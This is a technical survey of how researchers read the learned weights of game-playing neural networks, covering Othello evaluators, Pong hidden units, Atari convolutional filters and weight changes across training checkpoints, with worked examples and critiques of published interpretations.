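Leouski and Utgoff (1996), in *What a Neural Network Can Learn about Othello*, trained three kinds of network on about 15,000 games of self-play each. A plain network with 55 hidden units lost more than 60% of its games against Wystan, a program with several hand-made features. The best design combined three networks, for the opening, middle and end of the game, and beat Wystan more than 75% of the time. It played as though it had a concept of mobility (keeping many legal moves available) and of stable discs along the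 edges. Leouski and Utgoff looked for these concepts in the network's weights but could not find them.

They did find some evidence of mobility when they compared the network's values for two positions. It gave a clearly higher value to a position in which Black could move to a particular edge square than to one in which that square was already occupied. They also offered a simpler explanation, that holding discs near the centre and avoiding the outer squares tends to leave a player with more moves anyway.

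The researchers approximated the whole Othello network by a polynomial to get a picture they could read. The polynomial's first-order coefficients give each square's own contribution to the evaluation, and they depend on the outgoing weights as well as the first-layer weights. On a board map of these coefficients, the corners had large positive values and the squares diagonally next to them had large negative values. The penalty on these diagonal squares shrank from the opening to the endgame, which makes sense because a disc there is less likely to give the opponent the corner late in the game. The maps are symmetric because the network's design forced equivalent squares to share their weights.

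The polynomial's second-order coefficients, which describe pairs of squares, were harder to interpret. The coefficient for a corner and its neighbour along the edge was negative, so the evaluation drops when both discs are the same colour, whether they belong to the player or the opponent. This seems wrong for the player's own discs. Leouski and Utgoff suggested thinking of the opponent's discs instead. On that reading, the player is much worse off when the opponent holds both squares than when the opponent holds only the corner and the player holds the square beside it. But the coefficient applies equally to both players' discs, so considering only the opponent's makes the network's evaluation seem more sensible than it is.

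A simpler kind of Othello player has no hidden units at all. It has one weight per square, and its evaluation of a board is

$$v(x) = \tanh\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{64} w_i x_i\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is +1 for a black disc, -1 for a white disc and 0 for an empty square. The function $\tanh$ squeezes the sum into the range from -1 to 1 without changing the order of any two boards. Researchers call this a weighted piece counter. The program tries each legal move, evaluates the resulting boards and picks the best.

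Lucas, in *Learning to Play Othello with N-Tuple Systems*, prints the weights of a standard player of this type, which researchers use as a benchmark. They are heuristic values, not the product of a training run. The four quarters of the board mirror one another, so the top-left quarter is enough to show them all:

$$\begin{pmatrix}
1.00 & -0.25 & 0.10 & 0.05\\
-0.25 & -0.25 & 0.01 & 0.01\\
0.10 & 0.01 & 0.05 & 0.02\\
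0.05 & 0.01 & 0.02 & 0.01
\end{pmatrix}$$

This picture, mirrored into the other three quarters of the board, is the entire evaluator, so it allows exact predictions. Suppose Black can take a corner and flip one white disc on the square beside it. The corner adds 1.00, and the flipped disc goes from contributing +0.25 (a white disc on a bad square) to -0.25, so the sum rises by 0.50. If Black instead plays diagonally next to an empty corner and flips one disc on the next square along the diagonal, the sum changes by -0.25 + 0.10 = -0.15, so the player will always prefer the corner.

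The table also shows a weakness. Once Black owns a corner, White can never flip a black disc beside it on the edge, but the player still subtracts 0.25 from its evaluation for having one there. No other part of the evaluator could correct this. In a network with hidden units, we could only guess at this weakness from the same weights, because another unit might cancel the penalty whenever Black holds the corner.

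Learned tables also give the corners high values. According to Lucas, this tends to be the first thing a weighted piece counter learns, as anyone can see by watching its weights change. The update rule suggests why. It compares the evaluations before and after a move and changes each $w_i$ in proportion to that difference times $x_i$, much as policy gradient multiplies an error by the input. A disc in the centre may change colour many times in a game, so its contributions partly cancel, whereas a corner disc never changes colour, so $x_i$ has the same sign in all its contributions.

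Lucas and Runarsson (2006), in *Temporal Difference Learning Versus Co-Evolution for Acquiring Othello Position Evaluation*, compared this rule with co-evolution, which varies a population of players at random, lets them play each other and keeps the winners. Learning was much faster with the update rule, but well-tuned co-evolution led to better play and produced a weighted piece counter that clearly beat the standard table. They did not force equivalent squares to share a weight. Lucas reports that sharing weights speeds up learning, and that without it the better table took many games to learn.

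### Striped tracks in a Pong player

Karpathy arranged the images of 40 of his 200 hidden units in a grid. Several contain a line of alternating white and black across the screen, which he interpreted as the path of a bouncing ball. He described these units as multitasking because each responds to several places along its line, while the ball can be in only one place at a time. He expected the unit's sum to rise and fall like a sine wave as the ball moves along the line. ReLU cuts off the negative half of the wave, so the unit is active only at separate places. He attributed the remaining speckle to the lack of L2 regularisation, which is the same as weight decay in plain gradient training.

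His explanation is consistent with the arithmetic, which also has some consequences he did not mention. The input is a difference frame, so for a one-cell ball the unit's sum is the weight at the cell the ball just entered minus the weight at the cell it just left. The sum therefore measures how much brighter the picture of the weights gets from the ball's old cell to its new one.

If a track's weights follow a sine wave that repeats every eight cells and peaks at 0.10, the weights at cells 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are 0, 0.10, 0, -0.10 and 0. If nothing else moves over cells with nonzero weights, a ball that moves two cells per frame produces the following activity.

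| Ball moves | Weight where it arrives | Weight where it left | Sum | Unit's activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.00 | 0.10 | -0.10 | 0 |
| 4 to 6 | -0.10 | 0.00 | -0.10 | 0 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.00 | -0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 8 to 10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.00 | 0.10 | -0.10 | 0 |
| 12 to 14 | -0.10 | 0.00 | -0.10 | 0 |
| 14 to 16 | 0.00 | -0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

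The unit is on for two frames and off for two, as Karpathy expected. But it is as active when the ball reaches the grey cell 8 as when it reaches the white cell 10, because the ball has just left a black cell when it reaches cell 8. A reader who expects the unit to respond only at the white stretches will be off by a quarter of the pattern.

For a general speed, let the weight at distance $s$ along the track be $a\sin(2\pi s/P)$, where $P$ is the length after which the stripes repeat, and let the ball move $d$ cells per frame. The sum on arrival at $s$ is

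$$a\sin\frac{2\pi s}{P} - a\sin\frac{2\pi (s-d)}{P} = 2a\,\sin\frac{\pi d}{P}\,\cos\frac{2\pi (s-d/2)}{P}.$$

The cosine is Karpathy's wave. The factor in front of it, $2a\sin(\pi d/P)$, sets the wave's height, which depends on the ball's speed. The height is greatest when $d$ is half of $P$, so that each step takes the ball from the middle of a black stripe to the middle of a white one or back. In the example, the height is 0.20 when the ball moves four cells per frame, 0.14 at two cells and 0.08 at one. At eight cells per frame, the ball always lands on the same shade it left, so the unit does not respond even though the ball is moving along its track.

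A striped unit is therefore tuned to a speed as well as a line. Training should produce this tuning by itself, since faster balls should leave wider stripes. One could test the theory by measuring the stripes in images like Karpathy's and comparing their widths with the ball's speeds in the game, but he reported no such measurement.

The picture shows the ball's direction less clearly. When the ball moves back along the same track, every sum in the table changes sign, so the unit is active only on the four steps where it was inactive before. It responds to balls moving in either direction, but at different places, so its activity alone can't distinguish a ball moving right between cells 6 and 8 from one moving left between cells 4 and 2.

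The gaps also need explaining, because the right move for the paddle doesn't normally alternate as the ball approaches along a line. If the unit in the table has a positive outgoing weight, it pushes the paddle up on half of the frames and has no effect on the others. A second unit with the same track but with black and white swapped would be active on exactly those other frames. Random starting weights should produce both versions, since each unit strengthens the stripes that fit the frames on which it happens to be active at first. If this explanation is right, some of the 200 units should form such pairs. One could start by looking for pairs in the 40 published images, but finding out whether both units in a pair push the paddle the same way would require the outgoing weights, which the images don't show.

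Karpathy did not explain how he picked the 40 units, so it is unclear how many of the full 200 his "several" represents. Suppose ten of the 40 show clear tracks. If he drew the 40 at random, about 50 of the 200 units have tracks, with a margin of error from roughly 26 to 74. If he chose the clearest ones, the total might be no more than ten, which would leave most of the first layer doing something that nobody has described.

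### Images from before and after training

Phon-Amnuaisuk repeated the exercise with networks of 100, 200 or 400 hidden units and learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0001. A run of 20,000 matches took at least 40 hours. He found that all the networks improved, but he drew no conclusion about which settings were best. The improvement was gradual. The player with 100 hidden units lost by nine points on average after 4,000 matches and still lost by two after 24,000. He nevertheless describes the network whose activations he inspected as able to beat the built-in opponent.

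His figure shows the weights of 72 units as images, in nine rows of eight. The first row, from before training, has no obvious pattern. In the other eight, from after training, he sees clear patterns that look like trajectories of the ball, and he cites the first two of these rows. According to the caption, he chose the units at random, which makes his sample more informative than Karpathy's, but he does not count how many of the 64 trained units show a trajectory.

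The untrained row rules out the possibility that people might see tracks in any field of black and white speckle. Chance does produce many short tracks. A random image of 80 by 80 weights contains 5,680 horizontal lines of ten cells, and each has a 1 in 512 chance of alternating in sign throughout, which makes about eleven such lines per image. Alternating lines of 20 cells are much rarer, at about two across all 200 images. A long track is therefore less likely to be due to chance, and so is a bright one, because chance lines are no brighter than the speckle around them.

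The comparison doesn't show whether the tracks have anything to do with playing well. Pushing the weights in random directions also leaves marks, so a network trained on randomly assigned wins and losses might develop tracks too, in which case they would be a sign of exposure to the game. Phon-Amnuaisuk did not train such a network. His before-and-after rows show that something in the training made the pattern, but skill and exposure both increased over the same matches.

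Phon-Amnuaisuk discounted rewards by 10% per frame, compared with Karpathy's 1%, but did not explore how this might have affected the weights. Karpathy guessed that the decisive hit in a won rally comes about 20 frames before the point. At that distance, Phon-Amnuaisuk's discount leaves only 0.12 of the reward, while Karpathy's leaves 0.82. With Phon-Amnuaisuk's discount, most of the credit for a win goes to frames in which the ball is already near the opponent's edge and the player's moves no longer matter. Credit for a loss still falls mainly on the frames just before the miss, when the moves do matter. If the weights depend on credit as well as on where the ball appears, the two researchers' networks should have somewhat different tracks, and comparing them on the same scale could show this.

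Phon-Amnuaisuk also looked at what the hidden units did during play. He concluded from the 50,000 recorded steps that the units formed three sets, one each for the actions up, down and still. He then divided the activation patterns for each action into five clusters with k-means, a standard method that sorts data into a chosen number of groups. He found clear groups in both the 200-unit and 400-unit networks, and compared these groups to functional areas in the brain.

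Some of this grouping would appear in any network of this design, even one with random weights. The output for "up" is a weighted sum of the hidden activities, so units with positive weights to that output are bound to be more active on frames that lead to "up". K-means also returns five clusters whether or not the data contain five natural groups. The finding would be more informative if the groups were much sharper in the trained network than in an untrained one.

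Phon-Amnuaisuk also presents the images and the activity groups separately. The grouping would be more informative if he had shown whether units in the "up" set have tracks that end above the paddle and units in the "down" set have tracks that end below it. In his conclusion, he writes of a strong correlation between ball trajectories and appropriate actions, but he gives no coefficient.

### Are the units a dictionary?

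Phon-Amnuaisuk calls the first-layer weights a dictionary. In signal processing, a dictionary is a set of basic patterns that can be added in the right amounts to build any signal of a certain kind. On his account, each unit holds one such pattern. If the dictionary is complete, every frame activates the appropriate units, and the outgoing weights turn their combination into the appropriate action.

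A weak version of the idea, that some combination of units is active on practically every frame, is true but nearly trivial because it holds even before training. Each of the 200 units in a random network has an even chance of being active on any frame in which something moves, so the chance that none of them responds is 1 in $2^{200}$. Training therefore can't add completeness in this sense.

In the strong version, one could rebuild the frame from the units' activities. A set of 200 patterns can't do this exactly for a ball that may be at any of several thousand cells. It might do so approximately, and one could measure the error, but training doesn't reward a faithful copy. The network only has to produce the right probabilities for three actions. If two frames require the same move, the units can respond to both in the same way without making play worse. Leouski and Utgoff give an example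 from Othello, where their best network responded the same way to two very different boards.

A more modest reading fits the formulas better. Each unit measures how well the current change on the screen matches the picture formed by its incoming weights, and its outgoing weights determine how much a match counts for each action. On this reading, the network stores a list of situations and the preferred actions for each. The list may omit many situations and still work, provided that the move makes little difference in the frames it misses.

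### The missing paddles

The right move in Pong depends on where the ball is heading relative to the player's own paddle. Even 200 units that responded only to the ball would not indicate whether the paddle was too high or too low. A good player's first layer must therefore contain information about its own paddle, unless the ball's position happens to reveal where the paddle is.

Before he showed the weights, Karpathy suggested that a hidden unit might detect a scene such as a ball at the top and a paddle in the middle, but when he described the images he mentioned only the ball. Phon-Amnuaisuk also discusses only the ball in his text, though he writes in his figure's caption that the trajectories of both the paddles and the ball are visible. Neither describes what a paddle looks like in a unit's image, or how it combines with the ball's track.

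The paddle could easily change whether a unit with a track in its weights responds to the ball. When the ball in the table above moves from cell 6 to cell 8, it adds 0.10 to the unit's sum. Suppose that the player's paddle moves on the same frame and that the weights at its two ends contribute -0.15. The total is then -0.05, and the unit is silent. With the paddle elsewhere, the same step of the ball makes the unit active. Describing this unit as a ball detector accounts for the long bright line in its weights but leaves out the few dark cells at the edge of the screen that can switch it off.

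Paddles are also harder to spot than balls in this kind of picture. They move up and down in two narrow strips, leave marks only at their ends, and vanish from the difference frame when they stand still. Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, found that this disappearance hurt their Pong players, and fixed it by removing the option of not moving. Phon-Amnuaisuk kept that option, so his player's own paddle vanished from its input whenever the paddle stopped. The opponent's paddle is also worth looking for, since Neuwirth and Riley suspect that some of their players used it to estimate the ball's position.

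None of the people who described these hidden units used an image to predict a move and then checked the prediction. Karpathy learned from watching matches that his player waits for the ball, then dashes to hit it with the edge of the paddle, which sends it off fast and at a steep angle. His account of the striped tracks would fit the player equally well if it moved early and hit every ball with the middle of the paddle.

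## Convolutional filters compared across learning algorithms

Most networks that play Atari games from the screen use convolutional filters in their first layer. The main practical reason, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), is that applying the same weights at every position keeps the number of weights small. In the standard Atari design, the input is four frames of 84×84 grey pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and a fully connected hidden unit would need a weight for each. An 8×8 filter over four frames has 256 weights. Starting in the top-left corner, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by its weights and adds the results, then repeats this every four pixels across and down the screen, producing 20 rows of 20 sums per filter.

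Every one of these 400 placements contributes to the gradient. If $u$ is a placement and $j$ a cell within the filter, the gradient for that cell's weight in filter $k$ is

$$g_{kj} = \sum_u \delta_{k,u}\, x_{u+j}.$$

With plain gradient steps, a filter therefore ends up as its random initial weights plus a weighted sum of small patches from all over the screen. The sum doesn't retain where each patch came from. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, accordingly describes filters as detectors of local patterns.

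Speckle also means something different in a convolutional filter than in the fully connected Pong player, where it may mark a part of the screen where nothing ever moved. Each weight in a convolutional filter is applied to 400 pixels spread across the whole screen, so it almost always has some input to learn from. If the filter still looks random after training, the updates to its weights were too small or too inconsistent to hide the starting noise.

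### Motion across four frames

*Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that stacking four frames lets a network playing Atari judge speed. A filter is usually drawn as four 8×8 squares of weights, one for each frame, side by side with the oldest on the left. The network typically sees only every fourth of the game's 60 frames per second, so neighbouring squares apply to frames a fifteenth of a second apart.

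Suppose one row of a filter has a weight of 0.1 in column 2 of the oldest square, column 3 of the next, then columns 4 and 5, and zeros elsewhere. In the display, a white dot moves right from square to square. A one-pixel object of brightness 1 that moves right by one pixel per frame can line up with all four weights, giving a sum of 0.4. An object that stands still or moves left can line up with only one, giving 0.1. The filter is therefore selective for direction, but it responds on only one step in four because it is applied at positions four pixels apart. Wider patches of weights would let it respond on the other steps too.

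A filter with a shape that is white in one square and black in the next responds to something that appears, vanishes or blinks. A filter with the same shape and sign in all four squares responds most strongly to a stationary object of that shape.

In 2014, Guo, Singh and colleagues trained a network with 16 first-layer filters to copy the moves of a planning program that was far too slow to play in real time. *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search* includes an early set of pictures of these filters. Four come from Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. The researchers showed each filter as a strip of four frames, labelled the filters "submarine", "enemy", "diver" and "enemy+diver", and concluded that they capture parts of objects and their movements.

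The strips, however, show the pieces of input that made each filter respond most strongly, not the filter's weights. Even a random filter has a best-matching piece, and in Seaquest it may well contain a submarine or a fish, since little else stands out from the water. Guo and colleagues showed no random filters for comparison. The network also often ignored divers despite its "diver" filter, because the planner it copied didn't look far enough ahead to reach the reward for bringing six to the surface.

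### The Atari Model Zoo

The pictures discussed so far each came from one or two learning methods, so they couldn't show how much depends on the method. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put agents from seven algorithms into one collection:

| Family | Algorithms | How they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based | DQN, Rainbow, Ape-X | Predict the future reward of each move, using gradients |
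| Policy gradient | A2C, IMPALA | Make well-rewarded moves more probable, using gradients |
| Evolutionary | ES, Deep GA | Change weights at random and favour changes that raise the score |

The collection covers 55 games, with at least three runs from different random starts for each algorithm. All the agents have the same convolutional layers and the same four-frame input, which makes their filters directly comparable. Such and colleagues trained most of the agents themselves and took the DQN and Rainbow agents from Dopamine, an earlier public release.

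The researchers compared the filters by eye with filters filled with random numbers. Many of the gradient-trained agents' filters had spatial structure, and some resembled edge detectors, with a light band beside a dark one. Networks trained on photographs almost always develop sharp Gabor-like filters, which are patches of stripes that fade towards the edge. The Atari filters were never as sharp, and the researchers suggested that Atari screens may be too visually simple to produce such filters. The evolutionary agents' filters looked less regular than those of the gradient-trained agents.

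The gradient-trained filters usually repeated a similar pattern in all four squares, with fainter weights for older frames. This repetition is unsurprising because most of the screen hardly changes in a fifteenth of a second, so the gradient formula gives the four squares nearly the same updates. If the repeated pattern is symmetric, an object arriving from the left produces the same sum as one arriving from the right, so the network must combine several filters in later layers to detect direction.

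To measure the fading, Such and colleagues averaged the absolute weights for each frame and divided by the value for the newest frame. Older frames had smaller weights in Ape-X, Rainbow, DQN and A2C, but ES and the genetic algorithm showed no such trend. ES also used weight decay, so decay alone can't explain the difference. The researchers attribute the fading to the current frame's greater influence on the reward gradients. Comparing frames is cleaner than comparing two places on the screen, because each pixel value passes through all four frame slots in turn. The weights for old and new frames therefore receive practically the same inputs, so relevance to the learning signal is the likelier cause.

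### Does weight on old frames go with use of old frames?

An independent measure was available to check this. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, had trained DQN agents on 49 games and estimated, from 10,000 recorded games each, how much the agents relied on the past. For the step just before the current one, their measure is

$$M_1 = I(A_t;\, Z_{t-1} \mid X_t),$$

the information that the previous step $Z_{t-1}$ gives about the move $A_t$ to someone who already knows the current frame $X_t$. It is zero if the previous step adds nothing. To guard against chance, they recomputed the estimate 100 times with randomly drawn moves and kept a result only if it exceeded 95% of those values. The method uses no weights at all.

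Such and colleagues ranked the games by the ratio of DQN's average weight on the three older frames to its weight on the newest. They compared this ranking with eight games in which, according to Dann and colleagues, the agents use memory. The eight included three of the top four games and six of the top twelve. A random ranking would on average put fewer than one of the eight in the top four and about two in the top twelve. The two teams used separately trained networks, so the agreement reflects something about the games. The agreement supports reading a filter's frame weights as a rough sign of how much a DQN agent uses the past. However, Such and colleagues gave no correlation coefficient, and the check covers only DQN.

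### Competitive play with irregular filters

Such and colleagues report that the evolutionary agents' filters looked less regular than those of gradient-trained agents, even when the evolutionary agents had competitive scores. Judging agents by the regularity of their filters would therefore have rejected some that played competitively.

In Seaquest, structured filters accompanied both better and worse strategies. In all three runs, A2C, ES and the genetic algorithm learned the same poor strategy of diving to the bottom and shooting until the oxygen ran out. A classifier trained to identify the algorithm from a single frame confused these three with each other more than any others. Yet A2C's filters had visible structure, while those of ES and the genetic algorithm did not. The value-based agents also had structured filters, but they played in a more sophisticated way.

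An agent can play with random-looking filters because they still turn different patches of the screen into different numbers, and the later layers can learn to use those numbers. Evolution may leave the filters looking random because of how it changes the weights. The genetic algorithm adds random noise to all the weights and keeps the best 20 of 1,000 networks in each generation. The noise added to a weight isn't multiplied by the input $x_i$, so neighbouring cells in a filter have no particular reason to change together.

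ES approximates a gradient by averaging 5,000 random variations, weighted by their scores. But with more than a million weights, a rough estimate is that random noise contributes over ten times as much to each weight's change as the gradient does. The gradient's contribution can add up over many updates only while its direction stays the same.

Among gradient-trained agents, the orderliness of the filters is more informative about performance. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, describe the Zoo's result as a positive correlation between spatial structure and performance, and report the same in their own agents. The Zoo's evidence is a visual contrast between games. Filters often had structure in games where gradient-trained agents beat random play. In Venture, where DQN and A2C often failed to learn,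 the filters looked more random, consistently across runs.

Rewards in Venture are rare, and without rewards there is little error signal to change the first layer. Structure in the filters could therefore be a sign that a learning signal reached them, which is necessary for skill but not sufficient. If an agent was trained with gradients, speckled filters are a reason to suspect that training failed. Orderly filters don't show how good an agent is, since the A2C players have them and still drown. If nobody knows how an agent was trained, a lack of structure is hardly evidence that training failed.

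### Checking filter pictures against play

Such and colleagues also used synthetic inputs to check what the filters respond to. They started with four frames of random noise and changed the pixels step by step to make a chosen unit as active as possible. For first-layer filters of DQN and Rainbow in Seaquest, the results looked like edge detectors, which they took as support for their reading of the weights.

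For the first layer, however, the agreement is almost guaranteed. The unit computes a weighted sum, and among all inputs of a given overall strength, the one that maximises the sum has the same pattern as the weights. The synthetic input therefore essentially reproduces the filter, smoothed by the constraints the researchers added. The method is more useful for later layers, which no one can draw directly. In Pong, inputs optimised for third-layer units contained vertical lines and small ball-like objects, but Such and colleagues cautioned that these resemblances needed further checking.

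Watching the filters during play gives more independent evidence. The Zoo's software finds the patches of real frames that activate a unit most. One first-layer filter of a Rainbow agent in Seaquest always responded most strongly at the same place on the screen, and the researchers suggested that later layers might use it as a fixed reference point. The filter's weights could not have revealed that place, which depends on where the matching pattern occurs in the game. Another filter responded to blinking objects. In Seaquest, the oxygen meter blinks when it is low, and the submarine can blink before the air runs out. A black-and-white alternation between frames in the weights might show that a filter detects blinking, but not that blinking signals danger in the game.

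The software also makes videos that show all the activations beside the game. In a video of an Ape-X agent, a bright unit in the third convolutional layer followed the submarine, and the patch finder confirmed that submarines activated this unit most.

### Measuring filters instead of judging them by eye

Dai and colleagues wanted firmer evidence than visual impressions. Each of their agents controlled one of two simulated robot arms, Fetch or Jaco, which had to reach a target seen through a camera. Some agents trained in a scene with fixed colours. For others, the colours and textures of everything except the target changed at random at every step, a technique called domain randomisation. Some agents also received the positions and speeds of the arm's joints. Dai and colleagues trained each of the eight combinations five times, producing 40 networks.

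The researchers used three kinds of measure. The $\ell_1$-norm of a filter is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, so it measures size. Moments describe the distribution of the weights; skew, for instance, measures how lopsided it is, and kurtosis how heavy its tails are. Neither kind depends on where in the filter a weight sits. The third measure, power spectral entropy, does. After subtracting the filter's mean, one decomposes it into waves of different widths and directions and calculates each wave's share of the total power:

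$$\hat W_{uv} = \sum_{m,n} W_{mn}\, e^{-2\pi i (um/M + vn/N)}, \qquad p_{uv} = \frac{|\hat W_{uv}|^2}{\sum_{u',v'} |\hat W_{u'v'}|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{PSE} = -\sum_{u,v} p_{uv} \ln p_{uv}.$$

Here $M$ and $N$ are the height and width of the filter. The entropy is low when a few waves account for the whole pattern and high when the power is spread over many. It can't exceed $\ln(MN)$, which is 4.16 for an 8×8 filter. The formula gives these values for some simple 8×8 patterns:

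| Pattern | Power spectral entropy |
|---|---|
| Smooth, even stripes | 0.69 |
| One half white, the other black | 1.11 |
| Random noise (average) | 3.72 |
| A single bright cell | 4.14 |

The last row shows a weakness in the measure that Dai and colleagues acknowledge. A sharply localised feature spreads its power over all the waves, so it scores as disordered. A filter that detects the ball in Pong might be little more than a bright dot, and it would score as less orderly than noise.

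In the first layer, domain randomisation lowered the entropy, which indicates more spatial structure. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic for the gap between the two groups was 0.251, meaning that at some entropy value, the shares of filters below it differed by about 25 percentage points. The gap in filter size was only 0.072. The second layer showed the reverse pattern, with gaps of 0.285 for size and 0.044 for entropy. The moments showed no consistent trend across layers.

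All four gaps were statistically significant, but the tests pooled filters from all the networks. Filters that trained together in one network aren't independent, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty. Pooling also hides whether the individual agents with the most orderly filters performed best. Whether agents trained with or without domain randomisation did better depended on the test. With a red cube as a distraction, Jaco agents that received joint information reached the target 97% of the time after domain randomisation and 26% without it. In the plain scene, Jaco agents that relied on the camera alone succeeded 65% of the time after domain randomisation and 99.5% without it.

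Dai and colleagues also used statistics for the fully connected layers, because they concluded that even sophisticated pictures of those weights are difficult to reason about. In their networks, these layers come after the convolutional ones, so their inputs are not pixels. The concern is fair for such layers, but it applies less to a first layer like Karpathy's, where each weight corresponds to a position on the screen. Dai and colleagues also didn't trust a filter's appearance as a guide to its importance. Removing one first-layer filter lowered the agent's success rate from 81% to 72%, even though the filter's synthetic input was almost black.

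### Filter comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The newer comparisons of filters come mostly from image classifiers. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares four learning rules and untrained networks on small photographs. Each filter's score is the strongest wave in its spectrum divided by the average, so clearly striped filters score high. Filters trained with backpropagation, the standard gradient method, had the highest average score, 1.99, and random filters averaged 1.73. The standard deviations were around 0.5, so many random filters scored higher than many trained ones, and a high score for one filter is weak evidence that it has learned anything.

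*The Shape of Events* (2026) measures the correlations between neighbouring cells of a filter and between its colour channels. The researchers used one network's outputs to train others to rely more on edges. A network trained only on those outputs had much higher correlations than an ordinary classifier. A second version had first-layer correlations close to the ordinary values, and the researchers argue that its mechanism is spread across many layers. A first-layer measure could easily miss a similar change in a game-playing network.

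Recent work on reinforcement learning agents has moved further from visual inspection. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) joins all the weights of a small fully connected agent into one image-shaped array and trains a second network to predict from it how well the agent generalises. It also tries summary statistics of each layer in place of the array.

*Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) has the result most relevant to the evolutionary agents. It compares backpropagation with two rules that learn from random disturbances of the network's activity. Trained on a large set of photographs, all three produced broadly Gabor-like filters. With unrestricted disturbances, fine speckle covered the stripes, so learning by random trial can leave real structure beneath visible noise. Confining the disturbances to the network's natural patterns of activity reduced the speckle.

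The irregular ES filters might contain hidden structure in the same way. For each newly trained network, the Zoo includes a copy saved before training, so one could subtract the starting weights from the trained ones, smooth the difference, and compare its spectral entropy with that of noise smoothed in the same way.

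## How the patterns change through training

Phon-Amnuaisuk's images from before and after training show that tracks appeared, but not when, or whether other patterns came and went in between. Finding out requires checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Karpathy's first layer takes up about 5 megabytes, so a hundred copies of it would need only about 500 megabytes.

### Following one unit

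Within a training run, row $k$ of $W_1$ always belongs to the same hidden unit, so its images from different checkpoints can be compared side by side. This doesn't work across runs, because unit 57 in one run has no particular counterpart in another.

All the images need the same colour scale, or the speckle will seem to fade during training when it hasn't changed. In Karpathy's untrained player, the largest of a unit's 6,400 weights has a size of about 0.05. If the weights along a track later reach 0.10 and each image has its own scale, the speckle loses half its contrast.

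Subtracting the starting weights from each checkpoint removes the speckle and leaves only what the unit has learned. With weight decay, the starting weights shrink during training, so the subtraction has to allow for that. If 45% of the speckle remains, subtracting all of the original leaves a faint negative of it in the unused cells. Subtracting one checkpoint from the next shows what the unit learned in that interval.

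Three measures put numbers on such a series. The distance from the start is the length of the learned change, $\lVert W(t) - W(0) \rVert$. The cosine similarity between checkpoints $s$ and $t$,

$$\cos(s,t) = \frac{W(s)\cdot W(t)}{\lVert W(s)\rVert\,\lVert W(t)\rVert},$$

is 1 if the two images have the same pattern at any strength, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if one is the negative of the other. The share of squared weight on the set $U$ of cells that the game uses is

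$$\frac{\sum_{i\in U} n_i^2}{\sum_i n_i^2},$$

where $n_i$ is the cell's value in the weight-norm map.

Suppose a unit has four inputs. At first the player reaches only cells 1 and 2, and after some practice it also reaches cell 3. Nothing ever happens in cell 4. The weights below are invented.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Distance from start | Share on cells 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
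| Start | 0.1 | -0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 0.5 | -0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 0.5 | -0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.98 |

The share is 0.75 at the start because three of the four cells are in use, so only the rise above that level reflects training. The share also depends on which cells are listed. A list based on watching the early player would include only cells 1 and 2, and the share would fall from 0.94 at checkpoint 1 to 0.50 at checkpoint 2 while the player was improving.

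The cosine similarity between the two checkpoints is 0.79, but only 0.63 after subtracting the starting weights from both. Sharing the same starting weights makes any two checkpoints look alike, and in a large network this effect can be strong. In Karpathy's untrained player, a unit's row of weights has a length of about 1. If training has changed that row by a vector of length 0.5 at one checkpoint and by a completely unrelated vector of the same length at another, the full rows still have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

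No study of a game-playing network appears to show the same units' weight images at many points in training. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021) takes snapshots of the weights at set intervals, but uses them to plot the activity of the hidden units. *The Ladder in Chaos* (2023) measures how much each weight changes during training and notes that few earlier works had done this comprehensively. Between 10% and 40% of the weights in the second and output layers barely changed, while change in the first layer was relatively even. One of the two tasks was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, for which the network receives 11 numbers describing the robot's body. First-layer weights are unlikely to change as evenly in a network that takes the Pong screen as input, because nothing ever moves in some regions of the screen.

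### New play brings new screens

In reinforcement learning, the examples that shape a unit's weights come from the game as the agent plays it at that point in training, whereas in supervised learning they come from a fixed collection.

A network that misses every ball in Pong gets no frames of a ball leaving its own paddle. Once it starts to hit, balls travel back across the screen along new lines, and marks for those lines can begin to form in the weights. Without weight decay, any marks that early misses left in the area behind the paddle stay in the weights, even though the ball seldom goes there once the network plays well.

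*General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) compares checkpoints by the game states each one reaches. Updates changed behaviour most early in training, when the average score was still low. PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the player, changed behaviour in small steps, while A2C sometimes changed it considerably in one update.

Some algorithms also deliberately keep old screens in the training data, by storing past moves in a replay buffer and training on random samples from it. *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Grooten, Sokar and colleagues, 2023) used a buffer of a million steps. Its main training runs were also a million steps long, so the 25,000 random moves stored at the start stayed in the buffer until the end.

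There is indirect evidence that earlier training leaves lasting traces. *Dex* (2017) trains agents in one game environment, then continues training them in another. Afterwards, their saliency maps looked more like those from before the switch than like those of agents trained only in the second environment. This suggests that much of the earlier weights survived, but the comparison was made by eye and used saliency maps rather than the weights themselves.

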